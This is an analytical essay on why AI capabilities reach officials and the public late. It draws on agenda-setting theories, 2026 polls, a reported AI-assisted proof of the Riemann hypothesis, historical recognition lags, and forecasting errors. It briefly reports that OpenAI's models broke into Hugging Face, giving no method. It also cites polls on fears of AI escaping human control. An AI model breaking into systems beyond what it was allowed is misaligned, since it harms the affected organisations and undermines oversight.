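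### Three theories of how issues reach the agenda

Officials can recognise a capability for years without acting on it. Political scientists have studied why some problems get onto the agenda, the short list of subjects that officials are seriously working on, while others of similar importance do not.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is based on 23 case studies and on 247 interviews, conducted between 1976 and 1979, with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power wants them, while elections and shifts in the national mood happen on their own schedule. Occasionally a pressing problem or a political change opens what Kingdon called a policy window, a usually brief period in which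 a determined advocate can attach a ready proposal to the problem.

If Kingdon is right, a new AI capability should rarely produce a law by itself. Legislators will act when somebody has a workable proposal and the people in power want one, which could be long after the capability appears. They might also act when AI has done nothing new, because an election has changed who is in charge.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared how Congress and the press reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, is concentrated on a place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Such events drew attention, but how Congress responded depended on which groups were organised. Scientists and engineers pressed for measures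 to prevent earthquake damage, but no comparable group lobbied about hurricanes, and there Congress mostly discussed relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock over oil pollution legislation, and Congress passed a law the following year.

Birkland's findings suggest that an AI accident with identifiable victims would quickly lead to hearings and demands for action. New rules would probably follow mainly where an organised group already had a remedy in mind. A harmless demonstration, such as a mathematical proof, would probably prompt a much weaker response, unless people took it as a warning.

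*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay by Anthony Downs, describes an issue-attention cycle in public interest. Specialists know about a problem before the public does. Some event then alarms people, who are at first confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines but stays higher than it was before the cycle began, and agencies and programmes created at the peak often survive. Downs argued from the environmental movement and brief examples such as poverty and the space race, so his evidence is much thinner than Kingdon's or Birkland's.

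Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that alarm about AI will fade once people see what they would have to give up to slow it, whether or not anyone has dealt with the risks. Downs expected the cycle to apply best to problems that most people don't suffer from directly, so concern about AI may last longer if many people lose work to it. Frequent new capabilities might also keep people interested for longer than usual.

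### What moved officials before July 2026

Events before the summer of 2026 give each theory some support. The seven-fold rise in hearing witnesses after ChatGPT's release is evidence against the view that only disasters get officials' attention. ChatGPT had harmed hardly anybody by early 2023, but legislators and their voters could try it. The number of witnesses later fell from 131 to 102, still more than five times the 2022 figure. That fall fits the pattern Downs described, although two figures are not enough to establish a cycle.

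California's main AI safety law fits Kingdon's account best. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test the most advanced models before release. A report he commissioned then proposed frameworks for safety, transparency and whistleblower protection. In September 2025 he signed a law requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The main change in those twelve months was that he had a proposal he could accept.

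Birkland's account fits companion chatbots better, which people use for conversation and emotional support. In August 2025, lawsuits followed a teenager's widely reported suicide, and in October California enacted a law requiring operators of these chatbots to have safety protocols for users with suicidal thoughts. The harm had an identifiable victim, and a bill was already before the legislature.

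The federal government had also started to act on advanced AI before the summer's main incident. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that expanded agencies' oversight of advanced systems and asked developers for a month's access before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reported that the order also told agencies to prioritise protecting military and civilian government networks from cyber threats. The administration therefore accepted that AI mattered for cybersecurity at least a few weeks before the public heard that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

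### From the Hugging Face break-in to the Riemann proof

The break-in, which became public in July, met most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. However, its direct victim was a company, and few voters could have said how it had affected them. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times after 20 September, said that politicians as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon had called for federal action, with little result. The House of Representatives was in recess until November.

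The pressure in September came largely from people inside the AI companies. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for the industry and governments to coordinate the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

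Axios reported that by 14 September Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has also argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used the new term "super intelligence".

On 29 September, the day he signed the renaming order, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

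Kingdon's theory explains this outcome fairly well. By mid-September there was a widely publicised problem and there were many proposals, from Amodei's outside evaluators to a Sanders bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The politics were unfavourable, because the president opposed a slowdown and the House was away. A voluntary accord needed no vote and did not require Trump to reverse himself. But this is a weak test of the theory, since most observers would have expected no federal law while the president was against one. The theory can also explain almost any failure to legislate on the grounds that the window had not opened.

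Local politicians had fewer obstacles. In early October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) included a photograph of demonstrators outside City Hall calling for restrictions. AI also became an issue in the campaign for the 3 November midterm elections through data centres, which neighbours dislike for their noise. A candidate can oppose a data centre without having a view on what its models can do, so the attention to data centres is poor evidence that politicians had recognised a new capability.

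The Riemann proof is the best available test of whether a harmless demonstration can prompt demands for regulation. On 20 November, the day it appeared, Bridson of the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "of historic significance", in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Two days later Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence and not wait until 2027. Sanders cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for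 an industry-wide cap on AI development.

These reactions suggest that politicians responded less to the proof than to an executive's interpretation of it. A theorem about prime numbers has no obvious victims, but Wang connected it to a loss of control. Ansari complained about how many scientists and engineers had to issue warnings before Congress would act. Sanders, at least, had not changed his position, because he had already proposed his ban in September. He resembles Kingdon's determined advocate, who has a proposal ready and uses each new event to promote it. The calls also did not depend on verification. Common Dreams still described the proof as unverified, although the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it the day before Wang's post.

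A stronger test of the theories will come in 2027. The Contrarian's columnist wrote after the elections that the incoming Congress had shown it was eager to legislate. If it passes a law without a serious new incident, Kingdon's emphasis on political change will look right. If it acts only after AI causes an accident with clear victims, that would favour Birkland's theory. If interest fades, Downs's cycle would fit better.

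### What Americans told pollsters in September

Four national polls took place within about two weeks of Amodei's essay.

| Poll | Interviews | Adults | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 48% wanted a pause in AI development; 31% wanted it to continue |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | People wanted to slow AI development; very few wanted to stop it completely |
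| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | 39% saw a negative effect on society, 11% a positive one |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In all the polls, more Americans want AI development slowed than sped up. The size of that group, and whether it is a majority, depends on the wording of the question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. Support was lower in the Politico poll, where the question was about a pause, perhaps because a pause sounds more drastic. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that a government could safely slow it.

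Many people worried about extreme harm from AI. In a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Legislators could respond to the worry about misuse with rules on who may use the strongest models, but those rules would do little about a model that acts on its own.

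Supporters of both parties were concerned, though not equally. In AP-NORC's poll, as reported by the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 58 per cent of voters on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44 per cent on the right. CBS found that views did not closely follow party or age, but its questions covered the benefits and dangers of AI more broadly. Republicans may share much of the worry but be reluctant to support a remedy that Trump opposes.

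Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party on the issue, while 23 per cent put more trust in the Democrats and 21 per cent in the Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump had handled AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only 45 per cent said so about competing with China.

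Most respondents to the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent put safe and responsible development first and 23 per cent put staying ahead of the rest of the world first. The two findings are compatible, since a person can want the United States to stay ahead and still rank safe development higher. A politician who quoted only the CBS finding would give a misleading picture of what voters want most.

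Worry about losing control of AI extends beyond the United States. Naked Science and Russian Field surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November. Of these, 59 per cent thought fears that AI could escape human control were definitely or probably justified, and 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. The share who thought them justified rose from 49 per cent among people under 30 to 68 per cent among those over 60.

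### Whether events changed opinion

Among these polls, only the Reuters/Ipsos series allows a direct comparison over the late summer. The share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Opinion may have worsened, but the rise could also be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and if August's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²). With simple random samples, a pollster would need roughly 4,000 people in each wave to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 3-point change.

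Even a clear rise could have several causes. Between the August and September readings, a researcher resigned, Amodei published his essay, other executives backed it and Trump rejected it. Most people heard at least some of this, since 69 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed news of companies calling for a slowdown. The break-in became public before the August reading, so the 36 per cent probably already included any immediate effect it had.

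Polls taken further apart suggest that opinion on the pace of AI barely moved. By 1 June, before the break-in and all the September statements, 65 per cent of respondents had told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC found almost the same share in late September. The pollsters used different samples and wording, which could hide a modest change in either direction, but the September figure should have been noticeably higher if the summer's events had alarmed many more people.

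Opinion has changed more over longer periods, at least among the young. The Contrarian cites Gallup figures showing that 47 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024. A 20-point rise is much harder to put down to chance. But two polls so far apart cannot show how much of the rise is due to any incident rather than to job worries, data centres or two years of using chatbots.

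These American polls were all taken about two months before the Riemann proof, so they cannot show how it affected opinion. A poll taken just after the proof would also have been difficult to interpret, because AI was already in the news after Anthropic made the most valuable stock market debut in history the day before Alpöge's announcement.

Pollsters could test the effect of leaders' statements by showing a random third of the sample Amodei's case for slowing down, another third Trump's case against it, and the rest nothing, then asking everyone the same question. The differences between the groups would measure how persuasive each statement is when people read it, but not how many people encounter the statements in ordinary life or how long the effect lasts. Pollsters cannot schedule incidents, so to measure their effect they need to survey the same people often enough that one survey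 falls shortly before each incident.

Officials may also care more about how strongly voters feel than about how many agree. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still choose a candidate based only on taxes. None of the results above show how many people would change their vote over AI.

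## Measuring the delay between achievement and recognition

Polls cannot show how quickly the Hugging Face break-in or the Riemann proof changed minds, but researchers can make a cruder measurement for older cases. They calculate a group's recognition lag, which is the time from when somebody first demonstrated a capability to when that group accepted it.

The start and end dates of the delay both require judgement. The start date can be the first demonstration or the first version useful in practice, which may come years later. The end date needs evidence suited to the group whose recognition is being measured, such as published acceptance for specialists or a purchase for officials. For the public, the best evidence is a poll or, before polling existed, a change in press coverage. Where people dispute a date, the researcher should give a range. The shortest delay runs from the latest plausible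 start to the earliest plausible end, and the longest from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible end.

Both dates also have to refer to the same capability. If the start date is that of a flight lasting a few seconds and the end date is when people accepted that a 24-mile flight had happened, the result measures engineering progress as well as slow recognition. Telling people about a capability does not necessarily convince them, so the day a president receives a letter about it is only the earliest day he could have recognised it.

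### The Wright brothers

On 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in front of five witnesses. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. On 5 October 1905, near Dayton, Ohio, Wilbur flew just over 24 miles in 39 minutes, circling a field more than 29 times. Lancaster (2026) says in *The Wright Brothers built this plane* that the brothers took two years after the first flight to create a practical aeroplane, so October 1905 is also a reasonable date from which to measure the delay in recognition.

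| Evidence of recognition | Date | Lag from December 1903 | Lag from October 1905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* accepts the long flights | 7 April 1906 | 2 years 4 months | 6 months |
| US Army signs a contract | 10 February 1908 | 4 years 2 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Reporters watch flights in North Carolina | 11 May 1908 | 4 years 5 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Wilbur flies in public near Le Mans, France | 8 August 1908 | 4 years 8 months | 2 years 10 months |

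The specialist press recognised the Wrights' flights faster than the figure of 2 years 4 months suggests. In June 1904, Scientific American wrote that their machine "made a successful flight at Kitty Hawk". In January 1906, it published *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (1906), which doubted French reports of a much bigger achievement. The Wrights had reportedly flown 38 kilometres, and the magazine objected that the experimental model built by Samuel Langley, a rival inventor, had never flown more than a mile. Scientific American took about six months to accept each flight.

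The magazine changed its mind after sending questions to the seventeen eyewitnesses the Wrights had named to the Aero Club of America. Eleven replied, and the magazine published its conclusions in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), which also mentioned that a leading German aeronautical journal had called the reports an American "bluff". That December, the magazine ran an editorial titled *Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane* (1906). A researcher who wanted stronger evidence of acceptance could use the editorial as the end date, making the lag from October 1905 about fourteen months.

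Other specialists heard earlier. *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906) reports that a member read out a letter from the brothers at a meeting of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain on 15 December 1905, ten weeks after the 24-mile flight. *1906 Aero Club* notes that the Aero Club exhibited the crankshaft and flywheel of their 1903 engine in the same week that *Scientific American* published its doubts. Neither event proves that the members believed the claims, but both show how much the measured lag depends on which specialists a researcher chooses.

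Later accounts of the Wrights can mislead about dates. The January 1905 issue of *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, a beekeeping magazine, carried the first eyewitness report of a Wright flight. A Cornell University description of the issue, quoted in Truth in Aviation History (2017), places the flight at Kitty Hawk, but the magazine's publisher, A. I. Root, had watched the brothers near Dayton in September 1904. The introduction to an online reprint of *They Wouldn't Believe* (Harper's Magazine, 1955) claims that the world's media could not bring themselves to believe that men had flown. That is too sweeping, given what *Scientific American* published in June 1904.

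US officials turned the brothers down twice in 1905, the second time three weeks after the 24-mile flight. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission dates the first formal Army aeroplane contract to 10 February 1908, six months before Le Mans. The Army still required the machine to meet its specification, so the contract may show only that officials thought the claim worth testing. Orville completed the endurance test on 27 July 1909. If official recognition is dated to that test instead of the contract, it came 5 years 7 months after the first flight and 3 years 10 months after the practical machine, and it followed public recognition instead of preceding it.

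Public recognition is usually dated to Wilbur Wright's flights at Le Mans, which Smithsonian magazine's *1908 the Year the Airplane Went Public* says settled the matter once and for all. American newspapers had a chance to settle it three months earlier, when three reporters hid in the dunes near Kitty Hawk to watch. But few readers could see a flight themselves, and Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago* reproduces a drawing that the magazine based on observers' descriptions. Nobody polled the public in 1908, so any end date for public recognition is an inference from the press.

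### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Niels Bohr told a conference in Washington about it on 26 January 1939. American laboratories repeated the experiment within days, and newspapers reported it. President Roosevelt heard about fission in October, when an adviser brought him a letter from Albert Einstein warning that it might make a new kind of bomb possible.

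Newspaper readers could have known about nuclear fission some eight months before Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt. People often say that officials knew within a year and the public only in 1945, which is true of the bomb project but not of fission itself. The letter concerned a possibility, and Roosevelt took it seriously more than three years before anyone achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 2 December 1942.

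Secrecy then changed the order in which groups learned of the chain reaction. The officials in charge of the project knew almost at once, but the public and most physicists outside the project learned of the work only after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, 2 years and 8 months later. If the capability is instead a working bomb, first tested on 16 July 1945, the public's delay was three weeks. An AI company that keeps its strongest model for internal use could produce a similar order, with staff and perhaps a few officials knowing long before outside researchers do.

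### Chess, Go and chatbots

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a single game in February 1996 but lost the match. It won the rematch on 11 May 1997. The press was watching, so the public learned of the win the same day. Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine and asked to see its logs, but nobody disputed the score.

The result is different for the broader claim that computers reliably beat the best players. Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003, and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost one in 2006. Chess experts who did not accept the broader claim in 1997 were therefore not necessarily slow, because a six-game match between one computer and one player was weak evidence for it. The claim is no longer in doubt. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* says that people no longer have any reason to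 play such matches, because AI wins every time.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in October 2015. DeepMind published the result on 27 January 2016. Specialists could then study the games, but Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, still predicted that he would beat AlphaGo by at least 4–1. He lost 4–1 in Seoul in March. His error was partly excusable because Fan was a much weaker player and AlphaGo had improved since October.

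AlphaGo drew a much stronger reaction in East Asia, where tens of millions of people play Go, than in the West. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced about 1 trillion won for AI over five years, although it was unclear how much of the money was new. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. In July 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later described AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment.

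Western newspapers also covered the match heavily, but no Western government made a comparable announcement in the days after it. The White House published a report on AI that October, following workshops announced in May, but there is little reason to attribute it to the match. China's plan came sixteen months after the Seoul match and presumably had many causes. South Korea is therefore the only country in this comparison with good evidence for the length of the delay between the match and an official response.

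On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and simple code from a short prompt. Specialists noticed quickly, and the paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that December. Most other people met the technology through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, two and a half years after the paper.

ChatGPT used a later model than GPT-3, one that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The company had described an earlier instruction-following version on 27 January 2022, so a researcher who regards that as the first practical version would measure a lag of ten months to ChatGPT's launch. The launch is a weak end date, since a product's release does not show that anybody has accepted what it can do. In March 2023, Pew found that 58 per cent of US adults had heard of ChatGPT. For officials,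 a reasonable end date is 16 May 2023, when Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

### Whether lags are getting shorter

| Capability | Start date | Specialists' lag | Officials' lag | Public's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | December 1903 or October 1905 | About 6 months for each claim | 2 years 4 months to 5 years 7 months | 2 years 10 months to 4 years 8 months |
| Splitting the uranium nucleus | December 1938 | About 6 weeks | 10 months, for its possible use in a bomb | About 6 weeks |
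| Nuclear chain reaction | December 1942 | None inside the project; 2 years 8 months for most others | Almost none | 2 years 8 months |
| Beating the world chess champion in a match | May 1997 | Same day | No clear end date | Same day |
| Beating a leading Go professional | October 2015 or March 2016 | Up to 5 months | South Korea: 2 days to 5 months | Up to 5 months |
| Writing fluent text on request | May 2020 or January 2022 | About 6 months from GPT-3 | 1 year 4 months to 3 years | 10 months to 2 years 10 months |
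| Helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis | 16 or 20 November 2026 | 1 to 5 days | No clear end date | No survey yet |

The delay in recognising the Riemann proof can be measured from two dates because Levent Alpöge finished the proof before he told anyone outside. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that the timeline in Alpöge's letter ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, four days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November. Some members of Congress reacted within days, but their statements are too few to show when officials as a group recognised the achievement.

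The table is weak evidence that recognition is getting faster. Measured from the earliest start dates, the public took 4 years 8 months to recognise flight, 2 years 8 months to learn of the chain reaction and 2 years 6 months to encounter a fluent chatbot. But three numbers will fall in this order by chance one time in six. The pattern also disappears if the Pew survey replaces ChatGPT's launch as the end date, because the third lag then becomes 2 years 10 months. If the start dates are instead the practical aeroplane, the bomb test and the instruction-following model, the lags are 2 years 10 months, three weeks and ten months, which do not shorten steadily.

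Specialists could recognise results quickly long before AI. In 1939, physicists confirmed fission within weeks because they had the equipment to repeat the experiment. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and newspapers were reporting them by early January. The one-day check of the Riemann proof was faster but fits the same pattern, since anyone with suitable hardware could run the proof checkers. The speed of recognition may depend more on how easily other people can repeat a result than on the year it appears.

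Famous cases are a poor sample for measuring the delay. Writers retell the Wright brothers' story partly because recognition took so long, while X-rays rarely appear in discussions of slow recognition. Deep Blue and AlphaGo became famous through staged public matches, which almost guarantee a short delay. A list of famous cases will therefore mix those remembered for the delay with those remembered for the publicity, and neither kind is typical.

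A further bias makes recent lags look shorter than they are. A table of completed cases compiled in December 2026 can include a capability first shown in December 2024 only if its lag was two years or less. If recognition will take five years, the capability is not yet in the table. Driverless taxis may be an example. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, yet 54 per cent of Americans still rated AI below professional drivers in YouGov's August 2025 poll of ten tasks. Some of them may have had good reasons, but if they were wrong, the lag had already reached 4 years 10 months, slightly more than the public's longest figure for powered flight.

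A fairer test would start with a list drawn up for another purpose, such as every milestone in an old survey of AI researchers. The researcher would date each milestone, apply the same rule for recognition to all of them and keep those that the public has not yet recognised. Each unrecognised milestone would count as having a lag at least as long as the time since it was achieved, just as medical statisticians count patients still alive at the end of a study as having survived at least that long. This method would give a median recognition lag without discarding the slowest cases. The seven rows above cannot support such a calculation, so whether lags are shortening remains an open question.

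### Forecast errors as evidence of expert lag

Experts rarely announce when they accept that AI has reached a certain level, but some make dated forecasts. If they repeatedly expect a result much later than it arrives, they have probably misjudged what AI can already do or how fast it is improving.

The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 169 people, some of them subject specialists and others "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

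| Result by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

An event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such event does not prove a forecaster wrong. Four unlikely results together are stronger evidence. If the results had been independent, the specialists' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. These odds greatly exaggerate the error, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results. Still, both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters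 by more. None of the questions covered coding, so the results cannot show whether forecasters were as far behind there.

Something about AI in particular, rather than general caution about technology, led the forecasters to expect too little. The same people were too optimistic about clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 32, and specialists by a factor of 60.

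Their forecasts on all 38 questions also suggest that they made limited use of the evidence they had. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the groups' median forecasts did not clearly beat it. The comparison includes many slow-moving quantities that suit such a rule, so it does not prove that extending the trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

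### The forecast of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis

After Alpöge's announcement, Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reported that some forecasters had until recently expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, traces the date to a Metaculus question and says 2035 was still its central estimate days before the proof. That estimate was eight to nine years too late, depending on the month in 2035.

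Earlier forecasts gave later dates. In 2025, the page for casens' question *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) listed a median of April 2044 for the Riemann hypothesis, from 65 forecasters. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from June 2030 to February 2075, so forecasters put the chance of an answer by mid-2030 at roughly one in four. In November 2025, another Metaculus question, listed beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), had a median of December 2059 from 21 people. With so few forecasters, the median can shift by many years depending on how a question is worded and who answers it.

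The 2035 figure probably overstates how far behind active forecasters were. Mowshowitz points out that many people on the platform do not update their forecasts, so the real expectation was somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. The median had been in the 2040s as recently as July. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full result, which gave forecasters a strong reason to revise their estimates. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even this first proof in his lifetime, and he found the full proof far more shocking.

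Superinteressante's *Matemático da Anthropic prova Hipótese de Riemann, maior problema da matemática* (2026) quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, as saying on a podcast 35 days before the announcement that perhaps people would make progress by 2050 with AI's help. He added, "Who knows?" News reports often set this remark beside the 2035 forecast and present it less tentatively, as saying that the proof might come by 2050. Tao gave no probability, so it would be unfair to score his remark as a forecast that missed by 24 years.

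A few people predicted the timing correctly. Mowshowitz mentions Matt Schwartz, who in December 2024 bet at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and won $200. He also quotes a post from July 2026 that predicted the hypothesis would fall on 21 November, the day of the certification. The post also predicted that Gödel's theorem would fall the following February, so its author was probably not making a careful estimate. When thousands of people write about the future of AI, somebody will name the right day by luck.

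A forecast error is different from a recognition lag. Forecasters were wrong by more than eight years about when the proof would come, but specialists accepted it within a day of its release. The error is evidence that forecasters had not recognised how close AI and a skilled mathematician already were to a proof. If the median forecast was still 2035 after 16 November, forecasters also lacked information that only Alpöge and perhaps some colleagues had, and they could not have found it in published results.

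The wording of a question can add years too. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working on its own will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2033 in early 2025 and June 2035 that November. Alpöge's proof wouldn't count, because he guided Claude and no journal had published it by December 2026. A forecaster who predicted the proof exactly could therefore still have given a much later date for this question.

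Forecasters may also have misjudged the difficulty of the problem rather than the ability of AI. After the proof, some people suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than anyone had thought. Häggström calls this mostly "cope" and cites a reply from Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Soares conceded the point but added that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. His reply is relevant to how worried people should be, but it does not show whether forecasters misjudged the problem or AI.

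Results on many problems can be better evidence than a single result, provided that people choose the problems beforehand. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a company that tries thousands of problems and publishes its successes will mostly publish those that were easy for its model. The Riemann hypothesis avoids this selection problem because people had named it as a warning sign years before anyone solved it, but it is only one case.

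## Why recognition comes late, or too early

A long recognition lag can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. Another benchmark score will probably not persuade people who reject a result because they have redefined intelligence, but half an hour with a better chatbot might persuade those who have only used a weak free one. Most of the evidence on causes comes from psychology experiments that record how people judge AI, or themselves, on a single occasion. None measures how many months a particular cause adds to a lag.

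### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. According to his CV, the computer scientist Larry Tesler formulated his version in about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. His point was that many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

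Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the AI history *Machines Who Think*, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI programs that work and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. In a later essay for the website Edge, she argued that the dispute over whether machines think depends on a social rather than a scientific definition of thinking.

The computer scientist Martha Pollack complained that people come to see each solved problem as just another computer system. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* replies that any magic becomes technology once someone explains it well enough. The reply has some merit. Deep Blue chose its chess moves by searching about 200 million positions a second, and anyone who knew that could predict that it would be useless at everything else. But explaining how a system works does not reduce its capabilities, which are mainly what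 an official needs to know when deciding whether to regulate it.

The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested whether news of AI's progress changes what people value in themselves. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their main experiment. The researchers listed ten human attributes that AI shares, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and being moral. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. The result held across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, and in one of them, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce it.

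However, participants did not rate the shared attributes lower, although the researchers had predicted they would. The experiments therefore support only half of the traditional complaint. People gave more weight to what machines lack, but machines' mastery of logic did not lead them to value it less. The question was also about being human, and someone can value love more after reading about AI and still accept that AI is good at logic. This makes the experiments weak evidence that the AI effect delays recognition. They also took place before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

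Studies of art have found a similar shift in values. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after ChatGPT's release, contributors to Reddit art forums and critics on the website Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. In a preregistered experiment, people who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture did the same when they rated a human-made one. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. People may reasonably care who made a painting, so this effect isn't necessarily bias. They have much less reason to care who found a proof when they are deciding whether it is correct.

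### Moving the goalposts

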